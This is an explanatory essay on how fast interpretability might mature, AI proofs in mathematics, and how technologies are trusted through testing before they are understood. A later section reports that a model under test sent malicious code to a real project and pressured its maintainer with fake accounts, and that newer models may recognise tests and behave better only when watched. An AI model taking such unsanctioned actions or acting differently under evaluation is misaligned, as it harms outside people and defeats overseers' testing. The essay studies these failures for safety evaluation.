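If experiments were 100 times faster, the 21 years of experiments would shrink to about 11 weeks, but finding concepts would still take 9 years, for a total of 9.2 years. Even instant experiments would not bring the total below 9 years. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

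| Share of the 30 years spent on experiments | Experiments 10 times faster | Experiments 100 times faster | Experiments 100 times faster, concepts 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 70% | 11.1 years | 9.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 30% | 21.9 years | 21.1 years | 7.1 years |

How the time divides between running experiments and finding concepts matters more than how much faster experiments become. In the 70 per cent row, making experiments 100 times faster instead of 10 times saves less than two years, while finding concepts three times faster saves another six. With the same 70/30 split and experiments 100 times faster, the pooled median would fall from 25 years to about 8, and the median for a theory from 90 years to about 28.

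The history gives some support to each end of the table. Treatments did not multiply when reading DNA became cheap, so that step was probably not the main bottleneck. In psychology, a change of concepts mattered. Davies and Khakzar recall that in the 1950s most academic psychologists studied only stimuli and responses. The field could not explain how people learn language until it began to study mental representations in the 1960s. But quick experiments can also produce new concepts, as Benzer's did with phages. The calculation treats the two kinds of work as separate, so it probably overestimates the remaining wait.

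Quick experiments can also produce convincing mistakes faster. Heap found that autoencoders score well on untrained networks. The experiment was easy to run, but it came years after researchers began using such scores.

### What AI did for mathematics

If AI could both run experiments and find concepts, the last column of the table would apply. Mathematics provides the best evidence that it might. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

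The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers first confirmed that the files compiled and proved the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's shared library. Several independently written programs then checked the logic. Two had accepted the full proof by the evening of the announcement, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

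A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. The next day Anthropic posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which describes a method, found by an internal Claude model, whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Anthropic's proof is also in Lean.

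So AI can find ideas that generations of experts missed. But both problems were stated exactly, and a computer could check the answers. On such problems, an AI system can try many ideas and discard the bad ones without waiting for people to judge them. Understanding a model is a task with no such exact statement or automatic check. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers do not share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, and they list the formal definition of a feature as an open question.

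Some of their other questions are much closer to mathematics. One is how to calculate the exponents in scaling laws, such as the 0.34 and 0.28 in Hoffmann's formula, before training any models. Researchers can check whether a theory gets those numbers right, so AI may well speed up the theory of training before it speeds up explanations of a particular model's behaviour.

Even an exact answer may be of little practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's method stops simply trying every combination. For the version that achieves the main result, the problem must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation settled the theorists' question, but it won't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster.

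### AI agents that study networks

AI already does some interpretability research. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a group of agents that propose a hypothesis, test it using methods from a library of 32, check the evidence and try again. People set the goal and can guide later rounds.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten agents do one small part of this work. The agents searched 131,072 autoencoder features in a 2024 Google model for the one that best matched a given concept, such as Portuguese. A good agent would test a candidate feature on sentences in Portuguese and on English sentences about Portuguese, to check that it responded to the language and not the topic. Over 20 such tasks, the best agent scored 65.8, while features chosen by human experts scored 85.6.

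The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that responded to the right text. The best agent score was 92.9, compared with 98.9 for the experts. The agents were much worse at finding features that changed what the model wrote. Strengthening the best agent's features raised the concept's presence in the output by about 1.3 points on a four-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features. Tan and colleagues also found that agents designed sensible tests but often misread the results. The gap may be smaller now, because more capable agents tended to score higher and companies have since released stronger models.

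Haklay and colleagues gave an agent a more open-ended task than choosing a feature, which can at least be scored. They asked it to explain what each component of a known circuit does. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but the team came to doubt that this was a good test. Human researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before. In a wider check, it gave that token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time, so an agent could be marked down for a correct explanation that differed from the published one. The model behind the agent had also memorised one of the circuits and could list its components without running an experiment. Memory did not fully explain the results, though, since the agent did much worse when the team replaced most of its experimental results with noise.

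Researchers disagree about whether tools that look inside a model help these agents. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools have not given the agents clear gains over studying the model's behaviour alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a newer tool. One model turns a network's activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. Agents with this tool did better than those without it at finding the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data.

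AI also speeds up model development. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems are increasingly used to build their successors. If AI made both interpretability research and model development five times faster, researchers would learn five times as much in a year but also have five times as many new models to study.

### Explanations that people cannot follow

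AI might also explain a network in a way that no person understands. Something like this has already happened in mathematics. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a draft guide for human readers, runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. The draft dates from two days after the proof was announced, so people may come to understand the proof better.

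Mathematicians can accept a proof before they understand it when independent programs have checked every step, but no such program exists for explanations of a neural network. A readable explanation may also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training method does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the network is doing, and they used other methods to confirm their most important findings.

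Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and argue that some human oversight will be necessary unless we trust AI systems to police themselves. A theory that people can follow would give them a way to oversee those systems.

Without such a theory, people could still test an AI's explanation by asking what the network will do if they alter certain neurons, then altering them and checking the forecast. But anyone who accepted the explanation on that basis would be relying on its forecasting record, much as Liverpool's captains relied on the Holdens' tables without knowing the family's secret method.

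## Can a technology be trusted before it is understood?

Liverpool's captains could check the Holdens' tables against the water at every tide, so they did not need to know the method. People have relied on many technologies in the same way, including some that could kill them. They used trials, inspections and safety margins in place of an explanation. These worked when the tests resembled real use, and that resemblance is harder to arrange for an AI model that can recognise a test.

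### Ether and aspirin

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon cut a growth from the patient's neck. Surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year, although nobody knew how it worked. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed to anaesthetise an animal. Chemists could use this pattern to estimate the strength of a new anaesthetic, and for decades most researchers took it as evidence that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also block a protein with no fat around it. Researchers have since identified several proteins involved in anaesthesia, but they still disagree about how acting on these proteins causes unconsciousness.

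Anaesthesia became much safer in the meantime. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied about 600,000 American cases from 1948 to 1952 and attributed roughly 1 death per 2,700 cases to the anaesthetic. By the early 2000s the American rate was around 1 in 100,000 surgical patients. The two rates are based on different ways of counting deaths, but the fall is too large for that to explain. Most of the credit usually goes to better training, safer equipment and monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's oxygen runs low.

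Aspirin also went unexplained for decades. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made it in pure form in 1897. In 1971, 74 years later, John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain and fever. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) dates the explanation to 1995, when crystallographers showed where aspirin attaches to its target, which makes the wait 98 years.

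Long use had not revealed all of aspirin's dangers. Researchers linked it only around 1980 to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver of children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Doctors then warned parents not to give it to these children, and the number of reported American cases fell from 555 in 1980 to two or fewer a year by the mid-1990s.

### Trials, laws and safety margins

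In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients get a treatment. The groups should then differ only by chance in everything else, including causes nobody has thought of, so a large difference in outcome probably comes from the treatment. In 1948, British researchers reported such a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. Doctors could act on that result whatever they believed about how the drug worked.

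American law did not require this kind of evidence until after the thalidomide disaster. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom had severely shortened limbs, before the company withdrew it in Germany in late 1961. Grünenthal had not properly tested the drug in pregnancy, though tests on pregnant rats might not have helped much, because rats are largely resistant to this effect.

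The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data. In 1962 Congress passed a law that made companies prove a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA also reviewed drugs it had approved under the old rules, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

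Thalidomide itself returned to use before anyone understood how it caused birth defects. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests and used contraception. Researchers in Japan did not identify the protein through which it causes these defects until 2010. In the 12 years between, American doctors managed the known danger by restricting who could take the drug.

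Engineers had their own substitutes for a full explanation. From 1852 American inspectors tested steamboat boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Massachusetts in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code in 1914. Leaving out an allowance for weak joints, the highest pressure such a code permits in a cylindrical boiler is

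p = 2tS/(FD)

where t is the thickness of the wall, S the strength of the steel, D the boiler's diameter and F the safety factor. A boiler 1.5 metres across, with a wall 12 millimetres thick and steel that breaks at 380 megapascals, should burst at about 6.1 megapascals. With a safety factor of 5, its owner could run it at no more than 1.2. The gap covered whatever the designers could not calculate, such as hidden cracks and careless operators. As steel and inspection improved, the engineers reduced the factor to 4 and later to 3.5.

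A safety margin protects only against dangers that testing can reveal. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its cabin held air at a much higher pressure than outside, so the metal skin stretched and relaxed on every flight. The manufacturer, de Havilland, had tested a section of cabin at twice the normal pressure difference, and the section then withstood more than 16,000 ordinary pressure cycles before it failed. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, killing all 56 people on board.

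Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin tore open after the equivalent of 3,057 flights. The investigators concluded that de Havilland's first test had made its second unreliable. Doubling the pressure had permanently stretched the metal around the cabin's weakest points, and when the load came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those points and made them slower to crack. The Comets that carried passengers had never been loaded so heavily. Griffith's theory of fracture was 34 years old by then, but de Havilland had underestimated the stress at the corners of the cabin's openings. Later Comets had thicker skin and rounder windows. Manufacturers also began to fatigue-test complete airframes without overloading them first, and to design aircraft that could survive a crack.

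### Accuracy or explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine is right to value tested accuracy over explanation. Doctors can rarely justify a treatment from well-understood causes, as structural engineers can justify a bridge design. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for half a century without knowing why it works. Treatments based on mistaken theories have also harmed people. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue made recurrence less likely, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers also hoped that beta-carotene and vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took them developed the disease more often than those who did not.

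London concludes that some patients will be harmed if a hospital chooses a less accurate program because its doctors can follow the reasoning. He wants regulators to limit each program to tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases.

But the task can be hard to define. In one well-known case, a neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was correct for those records because doctors had usually sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. London sees this as a misuse of an accurate program, but testing the network on more of the same records would not have revealed the danger. Researchers noticed it because a second program trained on the same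 data had produced the asthma pattern as a readable rule. The explanation helped them discover that the test did not match the intended use.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box programs that act on their own, but not against every medical program that lacks an explanation.

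Zittrain worries about what happens when unexplained answers accumulate. He calls them "intellectual debt" because people benefit from an answer now and put off finding out why it works. He agrees that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because no one knows how it works. But machine learning extends the use of unexplained answers from drugs to almost everything, and people may lose track of where they have relied on them.

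An image-recognition program that does very well on ordinary pictures can still fail on unusual ones, and an attacker can look for these failures. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's program classified it as guacamole. They also painted a model turtle that the program classified as a rifle.

Unexplained systems that work separately can also fail when they interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book on Amazon priced at more than $1.7 million. One seller kept setting its price to 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price to 1.27059 times the first's, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Either rule would have passed a test against a seller with a fixed price. London's proposal to approve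 programs task by task could miss such failures unless regulators also test the programs together.

Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society depends on unexplained answers. Companies would deposit data and algorithms for academics to examine. Researchers would then know which explanations to look for first, though the balance sheet would not itself supply them.

### What does a clean record prove?

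Testing without an explanation has a precise limit. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It takes 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, and 3 million to support a rate below one in a million. A limit of 0.1 per cent may not be reassuring for a popular product, since a million uses a day could include 1,000 failures.

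The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 test questions are really 30 questions, each worded in 100 slightly different ways, and the wording makes no difference, a test with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

Above all, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind the tests leave out. After 3,000 clean trials on the other 99 per cent, the overall failure rate could still be about 1.1 per cent, and more trials of the same sort could not rule out a rate of 1 per cent. The thalidomide tests left out pregnancies, and the Comet tests left out cabins that had not first been pressurised to twice the normal level.

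### Models that recognise a test

Software, unlike a drug, can respond to signs that it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but a language model may acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it.

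The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to consider this possibility after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The attempt caused no harm. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

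The model had described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence to the contrary would have stopped the attack. They restarted the task in a simulation from a summary of the model's earlier work, which they edited to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So a model's answers to questions about an action can be a poor test of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

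The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The figure was 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

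A model that takes everything for a simulation may also behave worse in tests than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent its written reasoning described the results it was receiving as fabricated. The team still advises evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of a fault, because Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when he was real. All the scenarios involved cybersecurity, and the researchers measured suspicion mainly from what the models wrote, which may be incomplete.

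The 3/n rule can be adjusted to show how much recognition matters. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of the tests, only the others count. After n clean tests, the limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is about

3/(n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 95 per cent of 3,000 tests, only 150 remain, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent. Nobody can calculate the true limit for a real model without knowing what share of the tests it recognises.

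Partial knowledge of a model's workings may help people judge whether to trust it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers weakened internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The researchers learned, without fully understanding the model, that its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaved.

### Prescribing acne cream in Utah

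For narrow tasks, people can still build trust in stages. A one-year pilot in Utah, due to end in October 2027, lets a program from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500, the program issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

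The program may prescribe only preapproved creams and other topical treatments, only to adults, and not for severe acne. Physicians check its decisions about actual patients, so it is tested on the same task it will perform in use. If it makes no serious errors with the 500 patients in the second stage, the 3/n rule supports a serious-error rate below 0.6 per cent for similar patients.

The weekly samples are a weaker check. If one prescription in 1,000 contained a serious error and physicians reviewed 50 a week, they would need about 14 weeks to have an even chance of seeing one. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the program's recommendations in real cases, but some of the disagreements may be matters of judgement. Separately, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones,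 and that the program may count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

An earlier, broader Utah pilot lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for high blood pressure and depression, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software generally agreed with physicians in the pilot's first five months. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and urges caution, even though renewing a stable patient's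 prescription looks like a modest step.

### How much understanding does each use need?

Learning from staged use is acceptable only if people can recover from the mistakes it uncovers. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin. An AI agent with access to a company's computers is more like a boiler, because one failure can hurt many people at once. Its operators need safety margins, such as limited permissions, a closed network and a monitor that can stop it. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may miss an attack if the model's reasoning makes the attack sound legitimate. The "MRI for AI" that Amodei hopes for would help if it also worked on models and situations unlike those used to develop it.

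Some uses of a technology cannot be tested safely. Fermi's team could not learn to control a reactor in Chicago through repeated accidents, so they needed calculations they could trust before they withdrew the control rods. An AI system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, perhaps because it controlled weapons or trained its own successors, would need the same kind of mechanistic prediction. The 25 or 90 years that earlier sciences took to become predictive matter most for these uses, and much less for products that can be tested safely, such as acne cream.

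AI companies have so far accepted much shorter delays. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

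Six weeks is enough time to fix known security weaknesses and run many more tests. What Anthropic said it wanted is closer to that than to a theory of how the model works. At the 2.7 per cent yearly rate from the six historical cases, the chance of solving a problem in six weeks is about 0.3 per cent. If faster experiments cut the median wait to 8 years, the chance is still only about 1 per cent. A hundred people working for six weeks amount to about 12 person-years, roughly a third of the time people spent correcting the map of a fruit fly's brain.
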